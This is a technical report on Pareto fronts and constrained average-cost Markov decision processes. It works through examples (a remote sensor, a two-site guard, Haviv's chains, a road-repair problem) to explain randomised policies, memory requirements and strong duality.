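| Silent steps after a delivery | Transmissions per step | Average error | Prices at which this is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1 to 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.75 | 2.5 to 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 2.20 | 4.5 to 7 |

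Each price is the increase in error between neighbouring rows divided by the transmissions saved. Going from one silent step to two adds 0.417 to the error and saves 0.167 transmissions per step, so the two policies are equally good at a price of $0.417/0.167=2.5$.

Luo and Pappas compute the front for a pendubot, a two-link pendulum with a motor at only one joint. With $p_s=0.3$, a single threshold policy is optimal for every penalty value from 108.7 to 178.1. The front flattens as transmissions become more frequent, so each extra transmission reduces the error less than the one before.

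The pendubot is unstable, which puts a lower bound on $p_s$. The matrix that advances its state by one step has a largest eigenvalue of about 1.15, so the variance of the receiver's error eventually grows by a factor of about $1.15^2\approx1.33$ with each missed step. The average variance stays bounded as the cap rises only if this factor times the chance of a miss is below 1, which requires $p_s$ above about 0.25. Luo and Pappas write the condition with the norm of the matrix instead of its largest eigenvalue. Their example would fail that condition under the usual matrix norm, but it meets the eigenvalue condition that Leong and colleagues use.

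### Corners and edges

The general theorems apply to any finite unichain MDP with $K$ goals. The possible occupancy measures are the solutions of the linear programme's balance equations, so they form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces like a cube or a pyramid but usually in many more dimensions. Every goal is linear in the occupancy measure, so the achievable value vectors also form a convex polytope. The Pareto front lies on the boundary of this second polytope, because at any point inside it, another policy could improve all the goals at once.

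The counting argument from the road example explains why only one action per recurrent state has a positive entry at a corner of the first polytope, which makes the policy there deterministic. Along an edge, one more entry can be positive, so the policies at the two ends differ in exactly one state. Every corner of the shadow comes from a corner of the first polytope, but some deterministic policies end up inside the shadow.

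This makes it possible to search from neighbour to neighbour. An MDP with 20 states and 3 actions has about 3.5 billion deterministic policies, but each has only $20\times2=40$ neighbours. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) uses this idea for discounted rewards. Its algorithm solves one weighted problem to find a first corner and evaluates that corner's neighbours. It then keeps the adjoining faces that belong to the front and moves on to their corners. In test problems with three goals, 5 or 8 states and 5 to 7 actions, it found every face of the front. The paper proves "almost surely" that policies sharing an edge differ in only one state, since for rare parameter values, policies that differ in more states also share an edge.

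The front is a chain of line segments when there are two goals, but with three or more it can combine flat surfaces with isolated edges, so a list of corners is not enough to reconstruct it. Li, Ju and Shroff give a four-state example in which one corner is on the front but none of the surfaces that meet there are, and a single edge connects that corner to the rest of the front. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (Mifrani and Noll, 2025) describes a similar structure in problems that end after a fixed number of steps, where the efficient solutions form a connected set of faces that is generally not convex.

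The edge between two adjacent Pareto optimal corners can leave the front even with two goals, although Luo and Pappas also state that it never does. Suppose a problem has one state and three actions that earn (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.8). The first two actions are both Pareto optimal, and they are adjacent because they differ in one state. Mixing them equally earns (0.5, 0.5), which the third action beats on both goals. An edge lies on the front exactly when some strictly positive weights make the whole edge optimal. Here the first two actions tie only when the weights are equal, and then the third scores 0.8 against their 0.5. The sensor's front is unaffected because its thresholds form a chain along the correct side of the polytope.

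### Reaching the points between corners

To reach a point on an edge, the agent randomises in the one state $i_0$ where the two deterministic policies differ. Let $b$ be the weight on the first policy's occupancy measure, and let $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ be the fractions of time that the two policies spend in $i_0$. Luo and Pappas prove that the agent should follow the first policy at $i_0$ with probability

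$$\alpha=\frac{b\,\nu_1}{b\,\nu_1+(1-b)\,\nu_2}.$$

The proof divides a run into cycles that start at each visit to $i_0$. A cycle under the first policy lasts $1/\nu_1$ steps on average, and one under the second lasts $1/\nu_2$. If the agent chooses the first policy for a fraction $\alpha$ of the cycles, the first policy's share of the time is

$$b=\frac{\alpha/\nu_1}{\alpha/\nu_1+(1-\alpha)/\nu_2},$$

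and solving for $\alpha$ gives the formula.

In the road example from Arizona's section, always repairing leaves the road worn $1/6$ of the time and never repairing leaves it worn all the time. The limit of 0.30 requires $b/6+(1-b)=0.30$, so $b=0.84$. The probability of repairing a worn road is then

$$\alpha=\frac{0.84\times\frac16}{0.84\times\frac16+0.16\times1}=\frac{0.14}{0.30}\approx0.467,$$

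which matches the linear programme. The weight is much larger than the probability because a repair starts a long cycle, six periods on average, whereas a decision not to repair lasts only one.

An agency could also use the weight of 0.84 directly by choosing once, at the start, either to always repair (with probability 0.84) or to never repair (with probability 0.16). The expected share of time worn would again be 0.30, but in 16% of runs the road would stay worn for ever. Randomising at each visit avoids this.

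*Value of Communication in Goal-Oriented Semantic Communications* (Luo, Li and Pappas, 2025) extends the method to two policies that differ in many states. The agent picks a state that both policies keep revisiting. Each time it returns there, it chooses one of the policies at random and follows it until the next return. It must remember which policy it is following, but needs to store only the corner policies. If its energy budget changes, it adjusts the probability of choosing each policy without solving the problem again.

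### What weights find and what they miss

The usual way to explore a front is linear scalarisation, which maximises a weighted sum $\sum_k w_kJ_{r_k}(\pi)$ and repeats this for many sets of weights. If all the weights are positive, every solution is Pareto optimal, because a policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. If some weights are zero, a solution may leave room to improve a goal with zero weight.

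The converse holds when policies may randomise, since every Pareto optimal point of a convex polytope maximises some positively weighted sum. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves this for episodic tasks. The converse fails if policies must be deterministic. Suppose three actions earn (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). Neither of the first two dominates the third, but for any weights that add up to 1, the third scores 0.4 and one of the others scores at least 0.5, so no sweep over weights will find the third.

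Even when randomised policies are allowed, a sweep over weights in practice returns only corners. All points on an edge tie at the same weights, like the server's policies at a weight of 2, and a standard solver returns one deterministic policy. In the invented sensor example, such a solver will not return a policy that transmits 45% of the time at any weight. Many of the runs are also redundant, because every weight between 2.5 and 4.5 gives the same policy. Corners are enough for a user whose preferences are a weighted sum of the objectives, which is why *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) distinguishes the full set of optimal policies from a smaller set that covers every choice of weights.

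For two goals, Luo and colleagues replace the sweep with an algorithm called SPLIT. For any policy, the total cost $J_1+\lambda J_2$ is a straight line in $\lambda$. In the invented example, the line is $1+\lambda$ for the solution at $\lambda=0$ and $2.2+0.4\lambda$ for the solution at $\lambda=6$. The lines cross at $\lambda=2$, where both total 3. Solving the problem at $\lambda=2$ gives the policy with one silent step, whose total is 2.67, so it is a new corner, and the search continues on either side of it. If solving at a crossing finds no lower total, the two policies are neighbours on the front. Solving the problem seven times is enough to find the four corners and confirm the three edges between them. The number of solves grows linearly with the number of edges, and in the experiments of Luo and colleagues, approximate methods needed more than ten times as many to come close to the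 same front.

Some preferences are not weighted sums. For example, frequent transmission may wear out the hardware disproportionately fast. Luo and Pappas model this by adding a penalty $\rho(J_2)=200/(1+e^{-17(J_2-0.6)})$ to the average error. The penalty rises from about 31 at a transmission rate of 0.5 to about 169 at a rate of 0.7. Ordinary dynamic programming cannot minimise this total, because the penalty depends on the long-run average transmission rate and does not split into a cost for each step. Searching along the front finds the minimum, which in their example lies partway along an edge.

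They prove that a mixture of $K$ deterministic policies is always enough to optimise a strictly increasing scalarisation, which is one that increases whenever one goal improves and no other gets worse. Any policy that is optimal for such a function is Pareto optimal, so its value vector lies on a face of the polytope with at most $K-1$ dimensions. By Carathéodory's theorem, a point on a face with $d$ dimensions is a weighted average of at most $d+1$ corners, so at most $K$ corners are needed. Scoring a policy by its worst goal is not strictly increasing, because improving any other goal leaves the score unchanged, so some policies that maximise this score may be dominated.

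### Limits cut the polytope

Each limit on an average cost cuts off part of the polytope of occupancy measures. The remaining part is still a convex polytope, but it can have new corners, and the policies at these corners usually randomise.

Suppose an MDP has one state and three actions, and the average cost may be at most 0.1:

| Action | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
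| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |

Without the limit, action A is best on both goals and the front is the single point (1, 1). This point breaks the limit, so removing the unsafe points leaves the front empty, even though many policies satisfy the limit.

To find the safe front, let $p$ be the fraction of time spent on A. The limit requires $p\le0.1$. The two goals add up to 2 under A and to 0.8 under B or C, so their sum is $0.8+1.2p$, which is at most 0.92. Using A for 0.1 of the time and B for the rest gives

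$$0.1\,(1,1)+0.9\,(0.6,0.2)=(0.64,0.28),$$

and replacing B with C gives (0.28, 0.64). The safe Pareto front is the segment between these points. Any feasible policy that uses A less often can improve both goals by using it more, at the expense of B and C in proportion.

The safe front runs through the interior of the original triangle of goal values and contains no deterministic policy. B and C are both feasible, but mixing only these two gives goal values that add up to 0.8, and a policy that also uses A could do better on both goals. An algorithm that collects safe deterministic policies and connects them would therefore miss the entire safe front.

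Deleting unsafe points does work if the costs are first treated as extra goals to be minimised. For every point on the safe front, some policy with those goal values is Pareto optimal in this larger problem with $K+m$ goals. Consider the feasible policy with those goal values and the lowest total cost. Any policy that dominated it would also be feasible, and would either improve a goal or achieve the same goals at a lower total cost. Neither is possible, because the point is on the safe front and the policy already has the lowest total cost for those goal values. The agent's designer can compute the larger front, discard the points that break a limit, and then discard those that another remaining point dominates on the original goals. In the example, the larger front is the whole triangle, and cutting it at a cost of 0.1 exposes the right segment. However, the larger front may have far more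 corners.

### How many policies to mix

Treating costs as extra coordinates also shows how many deterministic policies a safe compromise may need. The $K$ goals and $m$ costs of a policy together form a point with $K+m$ coordinates, and all such points again form a polytope with deterministic corners. A safe Pareto optimal policy maximises a positively weighted sum of the goals subject to the limits. By strong duality, there are multipliers $\lambda_j\ge0$ for which it also maximises

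$$\sum_k w_kJ_{r_k}(\pi)-\sum_j\lambda_jJ_{c_j}(\pi)$$

without limits. Its point therefore lies on a face with at most $K+m-1$ dimensions, and Carathéodory's theorem gives a mixture of at most $K+m$ deterministic policies.

In the three-action example, the agent needs all three actions to reach the midpoint of the safe front, (0.46, 0.46). It must use A 10% of the time and B and C 45% each. Two actions are enough at either end of the front.

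Limits with slack do not add to the number of policies needed. If $r$ independent limits hold with equality at a corner of the set of feasible occupancy measures with the desired goal values, then $K+r$ policies are enough. With one goal and one limit this gives two, the number that *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) reports for several data sources that share a transmitter. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) describes a stronger result by Feinberg and Rothblum for MDPs that eventually stop. With one goal and $m$ limits, the $m+1$ policies can form a sequence in which each differs from the next in just one state.

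*Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (Sun and Pappas, 2026) proves the bound of $r+1$ for a sensor network with one goal and several limits. Only one sensor can transmit at a time. Each sensor's transmission rate has a limit, and so does the total rate. Because the total is the sum of the individual rates, the limits are not independent, so a network with two sensors and three limits needs at most three deterministic policies instead of four.

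In the numerical example, two sensors monitor three sources. One sensor delivers 90% of its transmissions, one step late, and the other delivers 55% immediately. The limit on the total rate is 0.5, which falls between the rates of neighbouring deterministic policies, so the optimal policy has to randomise.

The overlap between limits also affects their Lagrange multipliers. Sun and Pappas vary the first sensor's limit while keeping the second sensor's at 0.3. When the first sensor's limit is below 0.2, the two individual limits add up to less than the total limit of 0.5, so the total limit has a multiplier of zero and the first sensor's limit has a positive one. At 0.2, the multiplier for the first sensor's limit drops from 3.86 to zero, and the multiplier for the total limit rises from zero to 3.86. The first sensor's transmissions carry the same penalty on either side of the change, because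 each one counts towards both limits. An engineer who looked only at the multiplier for the first sensor's limit could wrongly conclude that its transmissions no longer carried a penalty.

The network is not unichain. If a scheduler never updates one source, the receiver's estimate of that source never changes, so one policy can have several recurrent classes. Sun and Pappas therefore have the scheduler start by randomly picking a pair, made up of a deterministic policy and one of its recurrent classes. The scheduler steers the system into that class and then follows the policy from then on. The limits hold in expectation, but a particular run may exceed them indefinitely.

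## Two small examples where fixed policies fall short

Sun and Pappas's scheduler picks its policy at random before it starts, because its network can settle into separate regions. The same difficulty appears in systems with only two states. It never arises in unichain MDPs. *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* (1989) proves that a feasible unichain problem has an optimal stationary policy for any number of limits on average costs. Outside the unichain class, an optimal stationary policy may not exist, and sometimes no stationary policy meets limits that a policy with memory can meet.

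### A guard with two sites

A guard is responsible for two sites. At each step she either stays at her current site, which counts as covering it, or moves to the other, which covers neither. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the long-run fractions of steps in which she covers site 1 and site 2. The guard is a made-up illustration of a two-state MDP that both Brázdil and colleagues and Yu and colleagues study. Yu and colleagues adapted the MDP from an example by Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2005).

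The MDP is weakly communicating, since the guard can always travel between the sites. It is not unichain, because a guard who always stays never leaves the site where she starts.

Suppose she starts at site 1 and follows a stationary policy that moves with probability $a$ from site 1 and $b$ from site 2. If both probabilities are positive, her visits last $1/a$ steps on average at site 1 and $1/b$ at site 2, so she spends $b/(a+b)$ of her time at site 1. Multiplying the time at each site by the chance of staying gives

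$$x_1=\frac{b(1-a)}{a+b},\qquad x_2=\frac{a(1-b)}{a+b},\qquad x_1+x_2=1-\frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

The sum is 1 minus the fraction of steps she spends moving, so it reaches 1 only if she eventually stops moving. With $a=0$ she covers site 1 for ever, and with $a>0$ and $b=0$ she ends up covering site 2 for ever.

Now suppose that she must cover site 2 at least half the time and wants to cover site 1 as much as possible. To meet the limit exactly, she sets $b=a/(1+2a)$, which gives $x_1=\frac12-\frac{a}{1+a}$:

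| Chance of leaving site 1 | Chance of leaving site 2 | Coverage of site 1 | Coverage of site 2 | Average visit to site 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0833 | 0.409 | 0.5 | 10 steps |
| 0.01 | 0.0098 | 0.490 | 0.5 | 100 steps |
| 0.001 | 0.000998 | 0.499 | 0.5 | 1,000 steps |
| 0 | any | 1 | 0 | for ever |

Stationary policies can bring $x_1$ as close to 1/2 as she likes, but none reaches 1/2, because the two coverages would then add up to 1. If she lowers $a$ to zero, she never visits site 2 and breaks the limit. The problem is feasible but has no optimal stationary policy.

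If the guard must cover each site at least half the time, no stationary policy is feasible. The linear programme from Arizona's highways still has a solution, which assigns half the time to staying at site 1, half to staying at site 2 and none to moving. The balance equations hold because she neither enters nor leaves either site. But the policy recovered from this solution is to always stay, so a guard who starts at site 1 never covers site 2.

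*On Linear Programming for Constrained and Unconstrained Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes* (Yu, 2019) pairs a stationary policy with a starting distribution that the policy leaves unchanged. For the guard, the pair is "always stay" and an even chance of starting at either site. Yu proves that optimal pairs exist for a class of constrained problems that may have infinitely many states. This result helps a designer who can choose where the system starts, but not a guard whose shift always begins at site 1.

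The gap also affects the Pareto front. If both coverages are objectives and there are no constraints, any stationary policy that keeps moving can improve both by moving less often. The only Pareto optimal outcomes among stationary policies are therefore (1, 0) and (0, 1). A plot of this front would show two isolated points, even though stationary policies can come arbitrarily close to every point on the line between them.

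### A coin toss or longer and longer stays

With one bit of memory, the guard can toss a coin at the first step to decide whether to stay at site 1 forever or move to site 2 and stay there. Her expected coverage is 1/2 at each site, so she meets both limits in expectation. But in every run she stays at one site and leaves the other uncovered, so she breaks one of the limits.

She can meet both limits in every run by making each stay one step longer than the last. After 100 stays she has made about 100 moves in about 5,150 steps, and her coverages are roughly 0.485 and 0.495. After 1,000 stays they are 0.4985 and 0.4995. Both tend to 1/2 because the moves and the current stay each take up a shrinking share of the time.

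The stays must not grow too quickly. If they last 10, 100, 1,000 steps and so on, each stay eventually outweighs all the earlier ones combined. The coverage of each site then keeps swinging between about 0.09 and 0.91, so under the pessimistic definition of an average it is only about 0.09.

This plan needs a counter that grows without bound, and Brázdil and colleagues prove that no finite-memory policy can replace it. Under such a policy, the guard's location and the memory contents together form a finite Markov chain, which eventually enters a recurrent class. If the class includes both sites, she moves in a positive fraction of steps and the two coverages add up to less than 1. If it includes only one site, she never covers the other again. Either way, the probability that a run meets both limits is zero.

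If she only has to cover each site 49% of the time, she needs no memory. Moving with probability 0.02 from either site achieves this in almost every run. But her visits vary greatly in length, so it takes about 120,000 steps for the typical random error in her share of time at each site to fall to 0.01. If a step lasts a minute, that is almost three months. A guard who can count to 50 does better by staying for 49 steps and then moving, which gives her exactly 0.49 at each site every 100 steps. So a little memory may be useful even when a stationary policy meets the long-run requirement.

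### Expectation and single runs in general

Brázdil and colleagues solve both versions of the problem for every finite MDP with known transition probabilities. They set a target for each of several long-run averages and ask whether some policy reaches them all. A limit on a cost is a target for its negative, so their results cover any number of goals and limits together. In the expectation version, the expected averages must reach the targets. In the single-run version, which they call satisfaction, a run must reach all the targets with at least a given probability.

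| | Expected averages | Averages of single runs |
|---|---|---|
| Memory needed to reach achievable targets exactly | One bit | Sometimes unbounded |
| Memory needed to come arbitrarily close | One bit | None |
| Time to check whether targets are achievable | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Shape of the Pareto front | Part of the surface of a convex polytope | Can be disconnected, with missing boundary points |

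In both versions, every point on the Pareto front is achievable if the policy has enough memory. The time needed to approximate the front grows polynomially with the size of the MDP and the required precision, but exponentially with the number of averages. Checking one set of targets is therefore much easier than mapping all the trade-offs when there are many goals and limits.

For expected averages, the check is a linear programme that extends the one for pavements. It uses regions, the largest sets of states in which the agent can stay for ever and travel between any two states. (Brázdil and colleagues call them maximal end components.) The policy first travels, then switches once to a second mode that stays within a region. It uses one bit of memory to record whether it has switched.

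Let $u(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ while travelling, and let $z(s)$ be the probability that it switches in state $s$. With starting state $s_1$, the new equations are

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbf{1}[s=s_1]+\sum_{s',a}u(s',a)\,P(s|s',a)&=\sum_a u(s,a)+z(s)\quad\text{for every state } s,\\
\sum_{s\in C}z(s)&=\sum_{s\in C}\sum_a\mu(s,a)\quad\text{for every region } C.
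\end{aligned}$$

The first equation counts arrivals and departures while the agent is travelling. The second makes the long-run time in each region equal to the probability of settling there. The values $z(s)$ must add up to 1 across all regions, and the occupancy measure $\mu$ must satisfy the usual balance equations and meet the targets. For the guard, one solution is $z=1/2$ at each site and $u=1/2$ for the move from site 1 to site 2, which is the coin toss.

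When the whole MDP is one region, the two versions agree on which targets are achievable. If some policy reaches them in expectation, then some policy, possibly with unbounded memory, reaches them in almost every run. Brázdil and colleagues prove this by taking a sequence of stationary policies that get ever closer to the targets and following each for longer than the one before. Each phase is long enough that the earlier phases, and the time the next policy needs to settle, have a vanishing effect on the running average.

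With several regions, the versions can give different results. In the single-run version, the agent first identifies the regions where it can meet all the targets, then maximises its chance of reaching one of them. Because there are finitely many combinations of regions, only finitely many probabilities appear on the Pareto front. A slightly stricter target can therefore make the probability of success drop suddenly.

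### Why one limit still has a price

The guard's problem may have no optimal stationary policy, so it is not obvious that a multiplier can give its optimal value. In a unichain MDP, strong duality follows directly from the linear programme. Yu and colleagues' theorem for a single constraint extends strong duality to feasible weakly communicating MDPs, where the optimal value is the supremum over feasible stationary policies, even if none attains it.

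Let $\mathcal P$ be the polytope of all tables that satisfy the balance equations, and let $\widehat{\mathcal P}$ be the set of tables that stationary policies produce from the starting state. The proof uses three inclusions:

$$\widehat{\mathcal P}\subseteq\mathcal P,\qquad \operatorname{relint}(\mathcal P)\subseteq\widehat{\mathcal P},\qquad \operatorname{ext}(\mathcal P)\subseteq\widehat{\mathcal P}.$$

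Here $\operatorname{relint}(\mathcal P)$ is the relative interior, the polytope without its boundary, and $\operatorname{ext}(\mathcal P)$ is the set of its corners. So stationary policies produce every table in $\mathcal P$ except possibly some boundary tables that are not corners.

In terms of her two coverages, the guard's polytope is a triangle with corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). She reaches (0, 0) by moving at every step. Stationary policies produce every point in the triangle except those strictly between (1, 0) and (0, 1) on the edge joining them. The set of points they produce is not convex, because it contains both ends of that edge but not the midpoint.

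The first inclusion holds because every policy's table satisfies the balance equations. For the second, Yu and colleagues show that an interior table has a positive entry wherever any table in $\mathcal P$ does. A weakly communicating MDP has a policy that connects all states except those transient under every policy. The interior table therefore has positive entries for all actions along those connections, so the policy recovered from it has a single recurrent class and reproduces the table.

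For the third inclusion, take any corner and choose a reward for which that corner is the unique best table in $\mathcal P$. An MDP with one reward and no constraints has an optimal deterministic stationary policy. Interior tables earn rewards arbitrarily close to the corner's, so this policy must earn at least as much as the corner. Only the corner earns that much, so the policy's table must be the corner.

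Yu and colleagues then prove strong duality in three steps. They first show that $\widehat{\mathcal P}$ and $\mathcal P$ have the same optimal value under the limit. If some interior table strictly satisfies the limit, they mix a little of it with the best feasible table in $\mathcal P$. The mixture is in the interior, so a stationary policy produces it, and its reward approaches the optimum as the added share shrinks. If no interior table strictly satisfies the limit, the feasible tables form a face of $\mathcal P$. Some corner of that face is optimal, and because it is also a corner of $\mathcal P$, a stationary policy produces it.

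Next, ordinary duality for the linear programme over $\mathcal P$ gives a multiplier $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ fixed, a corner of $\mathcal P$ maximises the combined reward, and stationary policies produce every corner. Replacing $\mathcal P$ with $\widehat{\mathcal P}$ therefore doesn't change the maximum combined reward.

When the guard has to cover site 2 at least half the time, the combined reward is $x_1+\lambda(x_2-\frac12)$. Always staying at site 1 gives $1-\lambda/2$, and always staying at site 2 gives $\lambda/2$. The larger of these is smallest at $\lambda=1$, where both equal 1/2, the correct supremum for the constrained problem. But staying at site 1 violates the constraint, and staying at site 2 earns no reward because site 1 is never covered. Every stationary policy that keeps moving has a combined reward below 1/2 at $\lambda=1$. In the server example, one of the stationary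 policies that tied for the highest combined reward met the constraint and was optimal. Here, no stationary policy is optimal, even though $\lambda=1$ gives the correct supremum.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis had noted the inclusions without a rigorous proof, but they did prove that policies with memory produce exactly the tables in $\mathcal P$, provided the long-run fractions exist. Yu and colleagues conclude that with one limit, restricting the agent to stationary policies does not lower the supremum. Their learning algorithm, covered in the next section, also assumes that an optimal policy exists.

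### What happens with several limits

Yu and colleagues prove their theorem for only one limit. The extension to several limits below is original to this report.

Suppose one stationary policy meets every limit with room to spare, so the problem satisfies the Slater condition. Mixing its table with a small share of any interior table gives an interior table that still meets every limit. We can then mix this new table with the best feasible table in $\mathcal P$, as in the proof for one limit. Linear programming gives one multiplier for each limit, and for fixed multipliers a corner is again optimal. Strong duality therefore holds under the Slater condition for any number of limits and, when there are several goals, for any weighted sum of them.

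The multipliers also stay bounded. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the Slater constant is $\delta$, the policy with slack earns at least $\delta\sum_j\lambda_j$ in the combined problem. The optimal value is at most 1, so the multipliers sum to at most $1/\delta$. Yu and colleagues give the same bound for a single constraint.

If the guard must cover each site at least 0.49 of the time, she can satisfy the Slater condition by moving with probability 0.01 from either site, which covers each site 0.495 of the time. If she then wants to cover site 1 as much as possible, the condition ensures that the multipliers give the correct supremum, 0.51. No stationary policy achieves this value, so the Slater condition doesn't guarantee that an optimal stationary policy exists.

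Without slack, the proof can fail because two limits may meet in the middle of an edge. Suppose the guard must cover site 2 at least half the time and spend a long-run fraction zero of her steps moving. The only feasible stationary policies take her to site 2 and keep her there, so $x_1=0$. The best table in $\mathcal P$ has $x_1=1/2$. The dual problem also has optimal value 1/2, with a multiplier of 1 on the coverage limit and 0 on the limit on moving. Strong duality therefore fails with a gap of 1/2, even though the problem is feasible.

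The result is also very sensitive to the limit on moving. If the guard may spend any positive fraction of her time moving, stationary policies can bring $x_1$ arbitrarily close to 1/2, whereas the best value under a limit of zero is 0. A designer who sets the limit to zero when a tiny positive number would do therefore loses all coverage of site 1.

The proof needs only a slightly weaker condition than slack, which is that some feasible stationary policy keeps using every action in every state that is recurrent under at least one policy. That policy's table is already in the interior, and mixing it with the best feasible table keeps every limit satisfied. No such policy exists when each site needs at least half the guard's time.

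### A move that cannot be undone

Now suppose the guard can move from site 1 to site 2 but cannot return, so the MDP is no longer weakly communicating. She covers site 1 forever if $a=0$, but if $a$ is positive, however small, she eventually moves and covers site 2 forever. If she tosses a coin at the first step to decide which site to cover, her expected coverage is still 1/2 at each site, but no stationary policy achieves even 0.4 at both.

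Brázdil and colleagues use this example to correct a 2007 paper by their coauthor Chatterjee, who had claimed that stationary policies can approximate the whole Pareto front of expected averages. The claim is false here because the guard needs to remember the result of the toss.

The example also shows that strong duality over stationary policies can fail in multichain MDPs. Yu and colleagues call this unclear, since the second and third inclusions may fail. If the guard must cover site 2 at least half the time in expectation, her best feasible stationary policy covers site 1 none of the time. The dual value is still 1/2, by the same calculation as before. Strong duality therefore fails with a single limit, even though the Slater condition holds, since settling at site 2 meets the limit with a slack of 1/2.

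If the limit has to hold in almost every run, the coin toss is no longer allowed, and even a policy with memory cannot cover site 1 in the long run. Considering only stationary policies then loses no reward. Ross and Varadarajan (1991), in *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint*, prove a general result of this kind for one reward and one average cost that must stay within its limit with probability 1. If any policy meets that limit, some stationary policy meets it with a reward as close to optimal as desired.

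### Haviv's example and Bellman's principle

The guard cannot reach a good average without memory. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) describes a different problem, using an example in which one region pays $10 a step and another pays $20. A stationary policy can be optimal at the start but look wrong once the agent is under way.

The agent starts in state $x$ and makes its only decision in state $y$. The three separate regions are chains 1 to 3. The expected share of time in bad states can be at most 0.125.

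| Chain | How the agent enters it | Reward per step | Share of time in bad states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | By chance, with probability 1/2 | $0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Action $a$ at $y$ | $10 | At most 0.05 |
| 3 | Action $b$ at $y$ | $20 | 0.1 |

From $x$, the limit forces the agent to choose $a$, so it expects to earn $5 per step instead of $10. If it had started at $y$, it could have chosen $b$, since 0.1 is within the limit. Bellman's principle, the basis of dynamic programming, is that an optimal policy is also optimal from every state it leads to. Here, the best policy from $x$ is not the best from $y$. In chain 1, the policy isn't even feasible if one reapplies the original limit there, because 0.2 is above 0.125.

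Chong and colleagues show that a version of the principle survives if the limit changes along the way. Let $p$ be the probability of reaching $y$, $d$ the original limit and $J_{\text{else}}$ the average cost if the agent goes elsewhere. The limit that remains at $y$ is

$$d_y=\frac{d-(1-p)J_{\text{else}}}{p}=\frac{0.125-0.5\times0.2}{0.5}=0.05.$$

With this stricter limit, choosing $a$ is optimal at $y$. Their theorem applies to any state the optimal policy can reach, provided suitable multipliers exist.

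The multipliers stay fixed as the agent moves between states. For $a$ to be the better choice at $y$, the penalty for a step in a bad state must be at least $100, since chain 3 earns $10 more and has at most 0.1 more bad time. An agent that starts at $x$ still faces this penalty after it reaches $y$. An agent that starts at $y$ with the original limit stays below it in either chain, so its penalty is zero. Haviv in effect asks why two agents in the same state, with the same future, should face such different penalties.

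One good reason is a budget shared by many systems. Suppose a company runs 1,000 machines of this kind and can tolerate an average of 125 in bad states at a time. By chance, 500 end up in chain 1, where an average of 100 are in bad states. The other 500 can therefore add an average of only 25, or 5%. Sending them all to chain 3 would add 50. If chain 2 has no bad states, the company can send half of them to chain 3 and half to chain 2, and meet its budget exactly.

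For a single machine the argument is much weaker, because no other machine uses up its budget. Once the machine has reached $y$, what happens in chain 1 does not affect it. Chong and colleagues relate this to time consistency, a requirement that the mathematician Alexander Shapiro proposed for decisions under risk. Under this requirement, optimal decisions should not depend on scenarios that the agent already knows cannot happen.

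The remaining limit can also become too loose to rule anything out. In the lottery example, the overall limit is 0.3, and careful spending after a loss leaves the person broke for 0.2 of the time. If the chance of winning is one in a thousand, the formula gives a limit of $0.2+0.1\times1{,}000=100.2$ after a win, although the fraction of time spent broke can never exceed 1. Being broke forever after a win stays within the overall limit whenever the chance of winning is at most one in eight, since at one in eight the average is $\frac78\times0.2+\frac18\times1=0.3$. The same plan would break a limit of 0.3 if that limit applied from the win onward.

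### Which consequences a limit should cover

Haviv's remedy is to require the limit to hold in almost every run. This rules out squandering the lottery prize, and it makes a policy feasible at the start only if it is feasible from every state it can reach. In his example, however, no policy meets this requirement.

Chong and colleagues point out that in some MDPs, including this one, a limit on every run is equivalent to a separate limit in expectation for each chain. In terms of the occupancy measure, the limit for a chain $C$ is

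$$\sum_{s\in C}\sum_a\mu(s,a)\big(c(s,a)-d\big)\le 0,$$

where $c$ is 1 in bad states and 0 elsewhere. If the agent never enters the chain, both sides are zero and the limit holds automatically. These limits are linear, so they can go straight into a linear programme.

They propose dropping the limit for chain 1 and keeping those for chains 2 and 3. The agent at $y$ cannot control whether the system enters chain 1, and a limit should cover only the consequences of the agent's decisions. Action $b$ is then feasible and optimal, whether the agent starts at $x$ or $y$.

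This rule is sensible for a single machine, but without a limit on chain 1, a designer's only reason to avoid that chain is the lost reward. Chong and colleagues maintain that the limit at $y$ should ignore chain 1 even if an earlier action affects the chance of entering it. In that case the earlier action needs its own limit, or the agent could accept a high risk of entering chain 1 for a little extra reward elsewhere. The rule also doesn't suit the company with 1,000 machines, whose total would rise to 150 in bad states.

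Under the single-run version of Brázdil and colleagues, the designer can instead require a run to stay within the limit with probability at least 1/2, the highest any policy can achieve here. Both actions at $y$ satisfy this, so the agent can choose $b$ and earn $20 per step in half of all runs. Unlike dropping the limit for chain 1, this requirement explicitly bounds how often runs may violate the limit. If an earlier action could reduce the chance of entering chain 1, the designer could raise the required probability to make the agent take it.

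### Computing stationary policies when regions are separate

If one bit of memory is acceptable, the linear programme of Brázdil and colleagues finds a suitable policy in polynomial time for any number of limits in expectation. Haviv's agent doesn't need that bit because it visits $y$ only once, so a stationary policy that randomises at $y$ makes only one random choice. The guard does need it because she returns to the place where she chooses, or stays there, and must remember that she has already chosen.

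Some early work on multichain problems allowed non-stationary policies. *Constrained Markov Decision Chains* gives an algorithm that minimises average cost subject to linear constraints on the long-run frequencies of states and actions. It uses Dantzig–Wolfe decomposition, which splits a large linear programme into smaller ones linked by a few shared constraints. Yu credits Denardo with a method for problems with one cost and no constraints, which finds an optimal stationary policy by solving a series of linear programmes, each over fewer states than the last.

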